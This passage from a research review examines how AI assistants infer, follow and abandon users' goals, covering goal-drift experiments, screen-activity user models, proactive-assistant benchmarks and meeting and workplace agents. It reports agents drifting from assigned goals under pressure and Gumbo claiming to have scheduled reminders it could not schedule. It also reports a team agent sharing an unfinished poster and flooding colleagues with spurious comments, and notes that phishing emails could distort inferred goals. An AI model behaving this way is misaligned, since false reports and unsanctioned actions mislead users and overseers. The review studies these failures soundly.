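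The models often found some of the missing goals but not all. Without answers, Qwen found 75% of the hidden goals in the rover problems and 44% in the blocks problems. The models also added goals the person didn't have. Qwen did this in 11% of its responses without answers and 36% with answers, which helps explain why its scores fell.

The simulated person probably caused some of this. Most of Qwen's questions were about mismatches between the plan and the goals, but DeepSeek had received only the goals and the questions. It sometimes invented reasons for steps in a plan it had never seen, and once claimed that the assistant's list was complete. A real person could explain her own plan. In other cases DeepSeek listed all the goals, which left Qwen with little to infer.

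None of the models asked a question in the first experiment. This is weak evidence about whether they usually ask questions, since the prompt requested a final answer and nobody was there to reply.

Sikes and Sreedharan don't report how well people do on these problems, and a perfect score may be impossible because a plan has by-products as well as intended results. If the robot must move block 2 to the table to free the block underneath, the plan doesn't show whether she also wants block 2 on the table. Similarly, an assistant reading about her past work can see that she copied the supplier's prices into a spreadsheet, but not whether she wanted the spreadsheet or only needed it to check a total.

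### Goals that agents are given and then abandon

Stating the goal removes the need to infer it, but an agent can still stop following it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, define *goal drift* as an agent's tendency to depart from its original objective over time. They tested four models as the manager of a simulated investment fund. They instructed the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and the available stocks made it impossible to do both.

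As the simulation went on, the agent received news and emails that favoured the other goal, though never a direct order to change. The drift score compares $\phi_e$, the share of the available money that the agent invested in line with its goal, with $\phi_b$, the share it invested that way without any pressure:

$$GD=\phi_b-\phi_e$$

If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. An increase counts as zero.

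With a plain statement of the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Also telling the agent that this was its "one and only goal" and that it should completely ignore the other nearly eliminated the drift.

Alternatively, the agents may have been inferring a goal. A fund manager who was told to maximise profit, and then hears from one stakeholder after another that emissions matter, might reasonably conclude that the instruction didn't cover everything her employer wanted. It fits this interpretation that the more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most from the plainly stated profit goal and responded most to the stronger wording. Messages also worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which fits too. If so, a goal statement should include what the agent should do when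 other people object. Someone who wants a neutral summary of the supplier review could add that the summary should stay neutral even though her colleagues' emails argue for dropping the supplier.

This interpretation explains the next experiment less well. The agent had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then return to reducing emissions. The instructions included all of this from the start, in the strong wording. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 rounds and more than 90,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). All the agents were worse at selling the stocks they already held than at choosing new ones.

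Arike and colleagues tested three possible causes of drift, one of which was that the original instructions were too far back in the text. When they replaced the first phase with meaningless filler of the same length, drift was much lower for nearly every model, which suggests that distance alone doesn't explain it. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes a similar result from a simulated vending-machine business, where breakdowns showed no clear link to how full the model's context window was.

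The agents might instead have been copying their own earlier behaviour. To test this, the researchers replaced the agents' earlier replies with random text, and the agents did worse as the amount of random text increased. The researchers consider this only suggestive, since most of the correlations weren't statistically significant. The measure is also indirect, because an agent that copies gibberish can't trade and so gets the maximum drift score.

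In the final experiment, models continued from each other's histories. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued from Claude's first phase than from its own, and Claude drifted more when it continued from GPT-4o mini's, though most of the differences were again not significant. Claude's earlier reasoning may have contained useful reminders of the main goal.

### Newer models and inherited drift

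In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. These models drifted slightly at most over 30 rounds of pressure, although they had the benefit of an even more explicit prompt. GPT-4o-mini, included for comparison, still drifted.

The newer models did worse when they took over a simulation in which GPT-4o-mini had strayed from the assigned goal. Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini continued to stray. Versions that reason before answering did better, but only the two GPT-5 models consistently returned to the goal. This matters for any assistant that takes over a half-finished file from a colleague or another agent, because the work so far may reflect a misunderstanding.

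When the inherited history also included a temporary goal that lasted 32 rounds, only GPT-5.1 reliably recovered within ten rounds. Most of the others identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the old stocks. Similarly, someone who asks for a case against renewing the contract might get a new introduction followed by three paragraphs written for the neutral version.

Arike and colleagues found that what a model said about its goal at the end matched how far it had drifted. Asking an agent about its goal would therefore have been an easy way to check those older models for drift. It would catch less now, because an agent may state the right goal while still holding the old stocks.

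Some of the failures Menon and colleagues measured came from underspecified instructions. GPT-5-mini fell short of the goal when the instructions didn't say that the money to invest included the stocks it already held. When the instructions made this clear, it followed the goal consistently. The other models improved little or not at all.

Drift may not always be bad. Menon and colleagues also put models in charge of a hospital queue and told them to put insured patients first, while messages and patient deaths pushed them to treat the sickest first. An agent that switched to treating the sickest first would score badly on goal drift, but many people would prefer it to one that didn't. How much an inherited history affected the models depended heavily on which setting they were in.

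### When the person changes the goal

People often change their minds partway through a task, and an assistant that kept to its first instructions would then be unhelpful. Menon and colleagues tested whether agents would follow such a change by rewriting the original instructions after 15 rounds, without sending a message to announce it. An agent that had been maximising profit now had to minimise emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently carried on as before, while Claude's reasoning version usually switched.

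The researchers can't tell whether the models that carried on failed to detect the new instruction or detected it but gave more weight to their own earlier work. Either way, someone who changes the first line of a shared brief from "neutral summary" to "case against renewal" can't assume the assistant will start again. Sending a new message that lists what has changed and which finished parts need redoing should be safer.

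In a further test, a user's message contradicted the original instructions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the original instructions in every run, while standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the Gemini models mostly did not. The study counts following the user's message as poor adherence, because the original instructions are supposed to outrank the user. If the same person wrote both, the later message would normally mean they had changed their mind, and following it would be correct. An assistant therefore needs to know both what the goal is and whose goal it is.

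### Approving a plan before the work starts

An assistant can also elicit corrections by showing the person its plan, as a list of steps, and waiting for approval. In the rent example, the step "pay from the current account today" would show the user both wrong assumptions before any money moved. If the plan said only "pay the rent", she would see neither assumption and would approve it, still expecting to pay by credit card. A plan exposes a misunderstanding only if it includes the detail that the two sides see differently, and neither side knows beforehand which detail that is.

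A plan can also fit several goals, as unlocking the red door did. "Read the report, pick out the main findings, write half a page" could describe a summary for the vote or for the proposal, so the assistant would learn little if the woman approved it. If the plan began by stating what the summary was for, she could correct a wrong guess.

Checking the plan for a half-page summary might take almost as long as checking the summary itself, but a payment or a day of unattended work justifies much more checking. No one approved a plan in any of the planning experiments above, so the results don't show how many misunderstandings a person would catch by reviewing one.

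Approval also covers only what the agent intends to do. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an agent with a plan may not carry it out reliably, and that a check at the end may find a deviation only after the agent has done a lot of work. Drift is hard to catch earlier because each step can look reasonable by itself. The paper's solution is a second agent trained to watch the first as it works and correct it when it strays.

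## Inferring goals from emails and screen activity

In a planning problem, researchers can check a system's inference against the hidden goal, but a real inbox or a week of screen activity comes with no such answer. They therefore usually ask the people who produced these records whether the system's inferences are correct. This evidence is closer to office work, but it relies on people to judge descriptions of themselves.

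### From an observation to a statement

The General User Model, which Shaikh and colleagues built in 2025, starts from an observation of the user, such as an email or a screenshot. A vision model turns screenshots into text. A language model then explains what the text suggests about the user, writes this as a statement and rates its confidence in the statement from 1 to 10. Next, the system searches its earlier statements for related ones and revises them to fit the new evidence.

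In one example, the system records, with a confidence of 6, that a user periodically looks at ice cream recipes while writing. It then adds, also with a confidence of 6, that he sent some to a colleague during a meeting. The revised statement is that ice cream recipes regularly distract him, with a confidence of 10. The language model estimates these numbers rather than calculating them. By Bayes' rule, two independent hints that each raise an even chance to 60% would together raise it to only 69%.

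When one of the researchers asked for help with "this section", the system used such statements to work out which section he had been revising, what feedback his co-authors had given and which papers he had just read.

### How often the statements were right

Eighteen people, most from a university, each gave the system their last 200 emails. They then judged ten statements from each of three versions of it.

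| Version | Judged correct | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Each email considered alone | 74% | no confidence ratings |
| Revision without retrieval | 73% | 0.36 |
| Retrieval and revision | 76% | 0.17 |

The differences in accuracy are too small to mean anything, but retrieval made the confidence ratings much better. The *Brier score* is the average squared gap between the confidence $p_i$ in a statement and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the statement is correct and 0 if it is wrong:

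$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

A statement with a confidence of 0.9 contributes 0.01 if it is correct and 0.81 if it is wrong, so the score penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A perfect score is zero, and a confidence of 0.5 for every statement would give a score of 0.25.

The score of 0.17 is only slightly better than the 0.18 a system would have scored by giving every statement a confidence of 0.76, since 76% of the statements were correct. The ratings may still be useful for picking out the safest statements, because participants judged every statement with the highest confidence to be correct. Most of the error came from correct statements with low ratings.

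Underconfidence is safer than overconfidence, but it leads to needless questions. If an assistant is right 79% of the time but reports a confidence of 0.5, it will interrupt the woman to ask about a throwaway draft it should have just written. The system came close to this in a later trial with screenshots. Participants judged 79% of its statements correct, but its Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by rating everything at 0.5.

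Most of the sample statements from the email study describe habits and attitudes. One person is probably a frequent traveller, another finds notifications from a website annoying, and a third knows that investments can lose money. None of these statements describes an outcome the person wants. They could help an assistant choose the tone or length of a summary, but not work out what the summary is for. The 76% figure is therefore weak evidence about goal inference. Some statements from the screen trial were closer to goals, such as one about a participant struggling to fix bugs in a research project.

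### Acting on the statements

That trial tested Gumbo, a proactive assistant built on the user model. Five people ran it for five days, and on the first day it collected information without showing suggestions. Gumbo decided whether to show each suggestion using the kind of threshold that Horvitz, one of the researchers, had worked out for LookOut. In Gumbo, however, a language model estimated how likely the suggestion was to be useful, how much it would help, and how much harm an unwanted or a missed suggestion would do. Too many suggestions still got through, because the rule didn't account for how many others the user had just seen. The researchers therefore added a limit of one a minute.

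Participants rated 25% of the suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7. For one participant, Gumbo worked out a moving schedule from messages with a roommate, including their budget and moving date. Others liked suggestions for things they hadn't thought of asking an AI to do. Another 21% of suggestions were on the right track but failed when Gumbo tried to carry them out. For instance, it claimed to have scheduled reminders, which it had no way of doing. Some other suggestions came after the user had finished the task.

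The failed suggestions show that a trial of an assistant is a poor measure of inference alone, because Gumbo could correctly infer what someone wanted and still produce nothing useful. It ran on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 VL, with Gemini 2.0 Flash for some tasks, and current models would probably carry out more of its suggestions.

### From screen activity to long-term aims

In *What Are You Really Trying to Do?*, Sapkota, Jörke and colleagues (2026) tried to infer why people do what they do on their computers. Their system, Tempo, uses Gemini 3 Flash to sort screenshots into four levels. An *operation* is a single event on the screen, such as opening a supplier's cost annex. An *action* is several operations with a shared intent, such as comparing this year's prices with last year's. An *activity* is a recurring pattern of actions, such as managing the supplier contract. A *striving*, the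 top level, is a long-term pursuit that may connect many activities, such as becoming someone whose judgement colleagues trust.

Before it starts, Tempo asks the user twelve questions about their roles, routines, sources of stress, recent changes and priorities in areas such as work, health and relationships. Sapkota and colleagues point out that Tempo does not ask for goals in these questions. But a user who lists her priorities has already stated part of what Tempo is supposed to infer.

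Fourteen people ran Tempo for a week and then rated the strivings it produced. Their accuracy ratings averaged 1.25 on a scale from −3 to +3. Two reduced versions of the system also produced strivings from the same screenshots, and participants didn't know which version had produced which.

| Version | Strivings rated 1 or higher for accuracy | Set reflects what matters to me (mean) | Strivings per person |
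|---|---|---|---|
| Full Tempo | 80% | 0.57 | 4.9 |
| No self-description | 79% | 0.79 | 6.1 |
| No self-description or hierarchy | 79% | 0.07 | 6.6 |

The self-description made individual strivings fit people's priorities better, with participants rating 87% of them positively on fit, compared with 73% without it. The self-description also caused some confident mistakes. One participant had to point out that they were not changing careers to become a software engineer, and another felt that Tempo had read too much of the questionnaire into mundane actions.

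The hierarchy mainly improved the strivings as a set. Without it, one participant's list included improving the feel of a computer game through repeated playtesting. The full system connected his work on the game to building a professional identity outside his degree. This description is closer to a purpose but goes further beyond the evidence.

For most office requests, the useful level is somewhere in the middle. An assistant summarising the supplier review needs to know about the vote, but not about the woman's hopes for her reputation. Participants rated the accuracy of only the strivings, so the study doesn't show how often Tempo was right about the actions and activities below them.

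### Letting people correct the inference

Users can reword a striving, move an activity to a different striving, merge two strivings, or delete the evidence for one. Tempo saves these corrections, and its later inferences must be consistent with them. When Tempo inferred that one of the researchers was trying to build social capital, the researcher could trace this to Slack messages about ethics approval and paperwork. Removing that activity led Tempo to regroup the messages under research.

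Participants edited strivings in two displays, one showing the full hierarchy and one showing only the screenshots behind each striving. With the full hierarchy, 93% felt they could see well enough how the system had reached its conclusions, compared with 43% with only the screenshots. When they had only the screenshots, people could often tell that a striving was wrong but not what had gone wrong.

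The two displays also showed strivings from different versions of Tempo, which may have affected the ratings. Participants edited only once, so the experiment shows that they preferred correcting the hierarchy but not that their corrections improved Tempo's later inferences.

Correcting a goal was harder than rejecting it. One participant said that when a striving was wrong, "I don't really know what the goal is myself", and wanted a few alternatives to choose from. The business students had the same difficulty when they listed their objectives, which suggests that a correction form should offer possible goals as well as a blank text box.

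### When the same actions fit two goals

Sapkota and colleagues argue that more data and better models can't always establish why someone acts. A person who compares housing costs, looks up schools and messages a partner about moving might want a stable home for a growing family. The same records could also come from someone who wants to leave a community where they no longer feel they belong.

In *Identifying User Goals From UI Trajectories*, Berkovitch, Caduri and colleagues (2024) measured this ambiguity in much simpler tasks. They used recordings of people doing known tasks on websites and Android phones, and asked two people and two models to name each task from the screenshots and clicks. An answer matched fully if completing the named task would also complete the real one, and vice versa. For example, "buy a train ticket to Edinburgh" only partly matches "buy the earliest train ticket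 to Edinburgh".

| Who named the goal | Full match, websites | Full match, Android |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 76% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58% | 57% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 44% | 59% |

In one recording, a user wanted a truck with 12-inch wheels and booked the only one on the list that had them. It was also the cheapest truck, and both people who watched the recording concluded that the user had chosen it for its price. Another task was to turn on the Wi-Fi, which was already on, so the recording showed only someone opening the settings.

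Both models date from spring 2024, and newer ones may well be better at reading screens, but they would still have no access to the wheel size in the user's mind. The people's scores roughly indicate how much of the goal a careful observer could infer, although these tasks were unusually easy to follow because each recording covered one task from start to finish. Real users switch between tasks, get interrupted and change their minds.

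A further observation, such as a search for wheel sizes, could have settled the truck example. The case of the person who wants to move is harder because both motives may be real, and that person then has some say in which one should guide the assistant's help. The argument is therefore strongest for broad purposes and weaker for details that the person has typed somewhere the system can read.

### Knowing when help is wanted and what it is for

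A proactive assistant has to decide whether someone wants help before it decides what to offer. *ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested these two decisions separately on more than 500 hours of real computer use, mostly by students. The recordings contain 28,528 events, and in about a quarter of them the person was using an AI system. In the first test, models saw the previous five minutes of activity and predicted whether the person was about to use an AI system. In the second, they predicted what the person would ask.

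| Model | Predicted correctly whether the person would ask | Predicted the right kind of request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.9% | 28.4% |
| Qwen3-Max | 59.3% | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.4% | 36.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 32.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on synthetic records | 62.1% | 34.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on real records | 74.0% | 42.1% |

The reported scores imply that people turned to an AI in about half of the test moments, so random guessing would score about 50% on the first test. GPT-4o-mini did little better because it predicted a request almost every time. DeepSeek's 64.4% was the best result without training.

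The scores for predicting the kind of request are weaker than they look. Across the whole collection, 35% of requests were for finding information. If the test had a similar mix, guessing "finding information" every time would do about as well as DeepSeek. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the best untrained score only to 38.2%. The wording of the predicted requests was also far from that of the real ones, with an average similarity of about 0.3, where 1 means the same meaning.

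Training a small model on 741 real examples helped more than switching to a much larger model. Longer records also helped, though going beyond five minutes did little to improve predictions of the kind of request. Organising a person's history into a network of linked habits raised accuracy on this test from 31.2% to 39.6%. But even the trained model got the kind of request wrong more than half the time.

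ProAgentBench also treats people as wanting help only if they asked an AI for it, so someone who didn't think of asking counts as not wanting help. Under this definition, some of the Gumbo suggestions that participants liked most would count as false alarms. Even a correctly predicted request may leave out the goal behind it.

An assistant can instead learn from how people react to its offers. In *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026), ten people used an assistant called Coco for a week. Coco treated a thumbs-up as a success, a dismissal as an unwanted offer, and a direct request made while it was silent as a missed opportunity. Its F1 score, which accounts for both kinds of mistake, rose from 0.199 to 0.515, equivalent to going from about eight mistakes for every welcome suggestion to just under two.

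On the first day, six of the ten users got no suggestions they found helpful, though all of them did later. The number of missed opportunities was probably higher, since people may want help without asking for it. No group used a version that didn't learn, so some of the improvement may have come from people getting used to Coco.

In the instructions Coco learned for one of the researchers, a visible "TODO" was at first a general cue to help. By the fifth day, Coco had learned to help when the researcher was filling in a TODO and to stay quiet when the researcher was only checking the document. This is useful for deciding when to speak, but not for working out what the document is supposed to achieve.

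Some evidence from simulated users suggests that an assistant can learn about timing better from users' reactions than from a description of their preferences. When Shao and colleagues gave three models the simulated users' full written preferences, all three scored lower than they did after learning from examples. Qwen 3.5 9B had an F1 of 0.39 with the description and 0.48 after learning. Using an assistant for a while may therefore work better than telling it how much help you want, even where stating a goal is quick and effective.

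### Can people judge what a system infers about them?

Self-judgement lets people recognise aims they would not have listed unprompted, as the business students did. One Tempo participant said that some of its strivings were so much in the background that she or he never explicitly thought about them. But people may also recognise themselves in descriptions that would suit almost anyone, which psychologists call the *Barnum effect*. For example, most adults would agree that they know investments can lose money.

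The accuracy ratings suggest this is a real problem. They stayed between 73% and 76% for all versions of the General User Model, and at 79% or 80% for all versions of Tempo. Either the parts the researchers removed didn't affect accuracy, or people accept so many plausible statements that good and mediocre inferences get similar ratings. The versions did differ in rankings and in more specific ratings.

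Flattery adds to the difficulty. Sapkota and colleagues saw several participants accept strivings without checking the evidence because they found something the system said validating. Someone might agree more readily that she is dedicated to helping others than that she avoids difficult colleagues. Mixing in statements inferred about another participant, or a few invented ones, would give a rough measure of how readily people agree.

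Outside judges would not necessarily do better. On Berkovitch and colleagues' Android tasks, two human observers' descriptions matched each other 94% of the time but the real task only 76% of the time. The observers made the same reasonable assumptions and therefore many of the same mistakes. High agreement among reviewers is therefore weak evidence that they have identified someone's goal.

The samples are also small and unusual. Five people tried Gumbo, and all of them knew the researchers or knew someone who did. Tempo started with 19 people, but five dropped out or had too little data. The remaining 14 had to be willing to let software record their screens. Shaikh and Sapkota each worked on both systems, so the two sets of results are not fully independent.

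Being recorded for a week may also have changed how people behaved. One Tempo participant worked harder than usual, another resisted distractions and a third blocked WhatsApp. The system may therefore have inferred goals that reflected how they wanted to appear.

### Predicting what someone does next

Researchers can avoid relying on self-judgement by comparing predictions with what people do next. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues, 2026) uses a month of phone records from 20 people, about 1,800 hours of screen time. Its model, LongNAP, takes a person's recent activity, retrieves its notes on similar occasions and predicts the next few actions. Training rewards predictions that resemble what the person then did.

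A language model scored this resemblance from 0 to 1. Only 17.1% of LongNAP's predictions reached 0.5, rising to 26% among those it was most confident about. A score of 0.5 is a generous standard. In an example of the scoring, a sequence that earned 0.52 correctly predicted that the user would move between a cricket video and a work dashboard, but got many of the clicks wrong. LongNAP still scored 39% higher on average than the best method that used prompts alone.

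One would expect this gap if records mostly describe the past, but the 17% isn't directly comparable with the 80% for Tempo, because predicting a sequence of actions is much harder than writing a statement that someone will accept. Predicting actions can also be the wrong way to test whether an assistant has inferred a goal. An assistant that knows about Thursday's vote may have no idea whether the woman will next open the cost annex or message a colleague. It could also correctly predict that someone will snooze the alarm for a fourth time without inferring any goal.

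A closer test would be to ask people at the start of each day what they wanted to get done, hide the answers from the system, and compare them with its guesses. The answers would be incomplete, but people would give them before seeing a persuasive description of themselves.

### The privacy cost

To infer that a summary is for Thursday's vote, an assistant may need to read the woman's calendar, her emails and whatever else is on her screen. If she told it about the vote instead, she would reveal only that fact. Much of the other material belongs to people who never agreed to let the assistant read it, such as the colleagues who wrote to her or the roommate whose messages shaped the moving plan.

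The General User Model has a filter that is meant to block information the user wouldn't want it to keep. The filter relies partly on what the user has shared before. Participants in the email study still flagged 7 of 180 statements as violating their privacy preferences. One was surprised to see friends' names. A participant in the screen trial had discussed a sensitive topic with others, and the filter wrongly treated this as permission to store it.

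Three of the seven flagged statements came from a participant whose profile included interests drawn from a phishing email. An attacker could deliberately send messages that change the goals an assistant infers for its user. If the assistant acts on a false goal without asking the user, it could do more damage than a wrong answer in a chat would.

Inferences can be more sensitive than the records behind them. Tempo's hierarchy, for example, combines a week of screenshots, each showing one moment, into an account of someone's motives. Sapkota and colleagues recommend protecting that account as carefully as a password. Users could pause the system or exclude applications, and software on the computer deleted screenshots with details such as card numbers before the rest went to Google's Gemini. But one participant forgot that the system was running, and controls that people must remember to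 use offer little protection in that case.

ProAgentBench's participants reviewed their own recordings and could delete anything, so the collection probably underrepresents sensitive work. An assistant's score on it may not show how well the assistant would do on work involving a personnel dispute or a confidential contract.

Coco kept its observations local, using a model small enough to run on one high-end graphics card. This avoids sending a continuous record of someone's screen to an AI company. It also meant that the researchers could count participants' reactions but couldn't inspect what Coco had inferred about the participants, so the detailed examples come from a researcher's own computer. Local processing doesn't protect people from anyone who controls the computer, such as an employer. Shao and colleagues warn that the same technology could be used for surveillance, and want users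 to be able to see, correct and reset what it has learned.

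## Meeting transcripts and shared workspaces

Emails and screen recordings mostly show one person at work, and that person can at least judge what a system infers from them. Meeting transcripts, team chats and shared folders are records of a group. Suppose the woman's team met to discuss the supplier a week before the vote, and her assistant has the transcript. It can find out who complained about late deliveries, what the new prices are and who agreed to check the penalty clause. But it can't assume that everyone wanted the same thing from the contract, or that they said what they wanted.

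### What people leave unsaid in meetings

A transcript is good evidence of the topics people discussed and any decisions they announced, but weaker evidence of why they met. *Are We On Track?* (Chen, Scott and colleagues, 2025) analysed 12 recorded meetings at a global technology company, each with between 2 and 24 people. Someone described an agenda aloud in eight meetings, but people stated specific goals in only four. An agenda lists topics, so "supplier prices" could be on it whether the team wanted to renew, renegotiate or end the contract.

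Participants often saw no need to state goals in recurring meetings because everyone already knew them. The goals a team shares most fully may therefore appear least often in its transcripts. In three of the 12 meetings, the goal became clear only during the conversation, and in seven a new topic changed the direction. An assistant that settled on a goal from the opening minutes could easily have kept one that the group had since replaced.

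Disagreement can also be missing from a transcript. Junior staff, and people who hadn't called the meeting, often noticed the discussion drifting but kept quiet because they didn't think it was their place to interrupt. In the transcript of such a meeting, everyone seems to agree. If three of the woman's colleagues said nothing when their manager proposed renewing the contract, the assistant can't tell whether they agreed, had given up or weren't listening.

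Colleagues may also have different ideas of what a meeting is for. Scott, Tankelevitch and Rintel interviewed 21 employees of a global technology company for *Mental Models of Meeting Goals* (2024) and found two ways of thinking about meetings. Some people treat a meeting as a means to an end, such as settling on a date or a design. Others treat it as an end in itself, a way to talk through topics, keep up a relationship or simply reserve an hour in everyone's calendar. One person can hold both views, even about the same meeting.

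Suppose the team talked about the supplier for an hour and decided nothing. A colleague who came for a decision would think the meeting failed, while one who came to hear everybody's worries before the vote would think it went well. An assistant that sums it up as "no decision reached" is judging the meeting by the first colleague's goal without saying so.

Some meetings deliberately have no specific goal. One person described a regular session where people talk about how they are feeling, and thought it shouldn't have a goal. Another called her loosely organised meetings "planned flexibility". An assistant that has to fill in a goal for every meeting will invent one for meetings like these.

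People also conceal goals. A sales employee told the interviewers that she wouldn't openly tell a customer she wanted more meetings with him and more information, but would work it into the conversation. A customer support manager left her worry about a late project out of the meeting invitation and raised it when the meeting began. The manager's purpose would appear in a transcript but not in her calendar, and the saleswoman's would appear in neither.

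Asking the organiser would often help, and everyone Scott and colleagues interviewed had done so at some point. But people sometimes held back for fear of seeming impolite, critical or ignorant, especially with customers. An assistant might be able to ask without causing offence. Some of Chen and colleagues' participants thought people would take a challenge from an AI less personally than one from a colleague. Both studies drew on employees of a single company. Scott and colleagues' participants had also volunteered for research of this kind, so they may think about meeting goals more than most people.

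### Goals extracted from interviews

Requirements engineering, the part of software development that works out what a system should do, offers a more direct test of what a model can get from a transcript. Analysts interview future users and turn the conversations into lists of goals, so researchers can compare a model's list with a person's. Sharfuddin and Breaux (2025) did this in *Generative Goal Modeling*, using interviews in which graduate students questioned each other for a course about familiar web applications, such as email or online shopping. The interviewee described what was on the screen and what they were trying to achieve, and the interviewer later listed the goals.

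The August 2024 version of GPT-4o read each transcript four turns at a time and listed any goals it found. The researchers ran this ten times because each run missed different goals. They then grouped similar goals and randomly kept one from each group.

The interviewers' lists contained 249 goals. GPT-4o found 173 of them, a recall of 69%. It missed the other 76 but found 30 that the interviewers had overlooked. The paper gives a match of 62%, which seems to come from adding those 30 to the 249 before dividing.

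Some of the 76 may have been lost in the grouping. For example, one group contained both "Push code to version control" and "Edit text-based files", so keeping one meant losing the other. When the model read whole transcripts, 84% of the phrases it cited as sources matched the text, compared with 94% when it read four turns at a time. It also found more goals near the beginning of the conversation and the fewest in the last tenth, which would be a problem in meetings where people work out what they want as they go along.

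GPT-4o rarely invented a goal outright, and the researchers found only two that the transcripts didn't support. In one, an interviewee had mentioned being unable to save or read posts offline, and the model turned this obstacle into a goal. In the other, someone had said how much they liked personalised playlists, and the model listed expressing appreciation for them as a goal. An assistant could make the same mistake with "we can't switch suppliers before spring", which states a constraint but doesn't show that anyone wants to switch.

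This is thin evidence about how well models find goals in meetings. The lists came from students rather than experts, and contained errors. For example, one interviewer listed searching for songs by title, though the interviewee had described searching by mood or keyword. The number of transcripts is also inconsistent, at 15 in the abstract and 34 in the body of the paper. The most important limitation is that the interviews were about goals, and the model was instructed to include only goals it could trace to specific phrases. The result therefore shows how well GPT-4o collected stated goals, which is easier than inferring unstated ones.

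*AI-assisted Script Management for Requirements Elicitation Interviews* (2026) already uses the extraction method to measure how detailed the requirements from an interview are. If the method misses more goals in some kinds of interview than in others, part of any measured difference between them will come from the method itself.

### Showing goals or interrupting to ask

A meeting assistant can check its inferences with the people in the room, but they are busy talking. Chen and colleagues built two aids to explore this problem and tried them with 15 knowledge workers, using recordings of the workers' own meetings. In both aids, GPT-4 inferred the goals from what people said, without anyone typing them in beforehand.

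One aid was a panel beside the video that listed topics as they came up and the goals GPT-4 had inferred, with coloured bands to show which topics served which goals. The other appeared only to ask a question. If no clear goal had emerged after five minutes, it asked what success would look like. If the discussion seemed to have wandered from the inferred goal, it asked whether the group was still on track. People could then vote to discuss the question, agree but skip the discussion, or disagree.

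The question got more people to come up with a goal themselves, while the panel mostly gave them goals to react to. When the question appeared, 13 of the 15 started by asking what they were trying to achieve. With the panel, ten started by interpreting the goals on the screen. Reacting to those goals was sometimes useful. Four people noticed unplanned goals that had emerged, and four named goals that GPT-4 had missed.

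Each design had its own drawbacks:

| Problem | Panel | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 6 of 15 tended to overlook it | 4 of 15 found it intrusive, and 5 felt pressure to respond |
| Information | 5 of 15 found it too much to follow | 6 of 15 found it irrelevant or too thin |
| Mistakes | 6 of 15 accepted goals they later found inaccurate | 6 of 15 were quick to notice errors and lost patience |
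| Feeling judged | 4 of 11 non-managers felt exposed | 6 of 11 non-managers feared being called out for going off topic |

The row on mistakes matters most for goal inference. Six people initially thought the goals in the panel were right, then found discrepancies when the interviewer questioned them further. One said the goals and topics looked good, but a little later wanted to attach a topic to a different goal. A wrong question was harder to overlook because somebody had to respond to it. One participant said they would be frustrated to get a question about a topic they had just covered. Another got a question about the meeting's purpose just after the group had agreed on it, because the system took time to process the conversation.

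So an assistant shouldn't treat a goal as confirmed just because it was on the screen and nobody objected. That includes "For Thursday's vote", the line at the top of the woman's summary, although it is short and specific enough for her to check at a glance. She might skim past a panel of eight inferred goals.

The study can't show how often GPT-4 was right, because the researchers didn't formally evaluate its output. They also chose clips in which it had found a goal or a reason to ask a question. People watching a recording can only imagine how an interruption would feel. Current models would probably respond faster and make fewer errors, but they would still have trouble with anything that nobody said aloud. One participant wanted the agenda items from a slide on the screen from the start, but a system that only processes speech could not read the slide. Several participants wanted to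 enter the goals themselves and correct the AI's mistakes.

### An agent that had the files but missed the rules

Giving the assistant access to slides, chats and folders would fill some of these gaps. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) studied an AI agent with this kind of access. Over five months, more than 20 teams at a large technology company added the agent to their chats, documents and bug trackers. It could act without being asked, for example by filing bugs or scheduling meetings. The researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams in June and July 2026.

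The agent often had the right document but misjudged what people were doing with it. It treated every file in a shared folder as equally current, so it quoted old or speculative notes as settled fact. When two versions of a document differed, it mistook the change for a contradiction. One morning, a team found a long series of comments from the agent about supposed errors, and the developers lost time reviewing them. If the woman's folder held last year's case for replacing the supplier, an agent like this might present it as the team's position.

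The agent also had trouble judging when it had permission to share work. Someone in a team chat asked how a colleague's poster was going, and the colleague replied that it was looking good and they couldn't wait to show everyone. The agent posted the link. The poster was in the team's folder, so everyone was allowed to see it, but it wasn't finished. The agent had correctly inferred that people wanted to see the poster, but missed that the colleague wanted to choose when to show it.

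In another team, it tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs. It had found the vice-president in the organisation but did not infer that people at that level don't fix bugs. Elsewhere it turned casual brainstorming into documents that nobody opened, and mistook a lively debate for a conflict. It offered two people who were happily arguing in the chat a meeting that neither had asked for, and one of them had to decline it. A proactive assistant's wrong guess can therefore inconvenience people who never used it.

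Even a small reaction from the agent could mislead people. One participant described asking for help in a group chat. The agent responded to the thread, and colleagues assumed somebody was already dealing with the problem, so none of them helped.

To protect privacy, the developers set a firm rule that kept one-to-one conversations with the agent out of the group chat's context. This prevented leaks, but it also meant people couldn't raise a concern with the agent in confidence and trust it to act on that concern discreetly, as they would with a good project manager. Teams could also tag a file to stop the agent reading it. A tag would have protected the poster, but only if its owner had thought to add one, and then the agent couldn't have helped with the poster at all. A label such as "draft, don't share before Friday" would have been more useful than the rule or the tag, provided the agent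 obeyed it.

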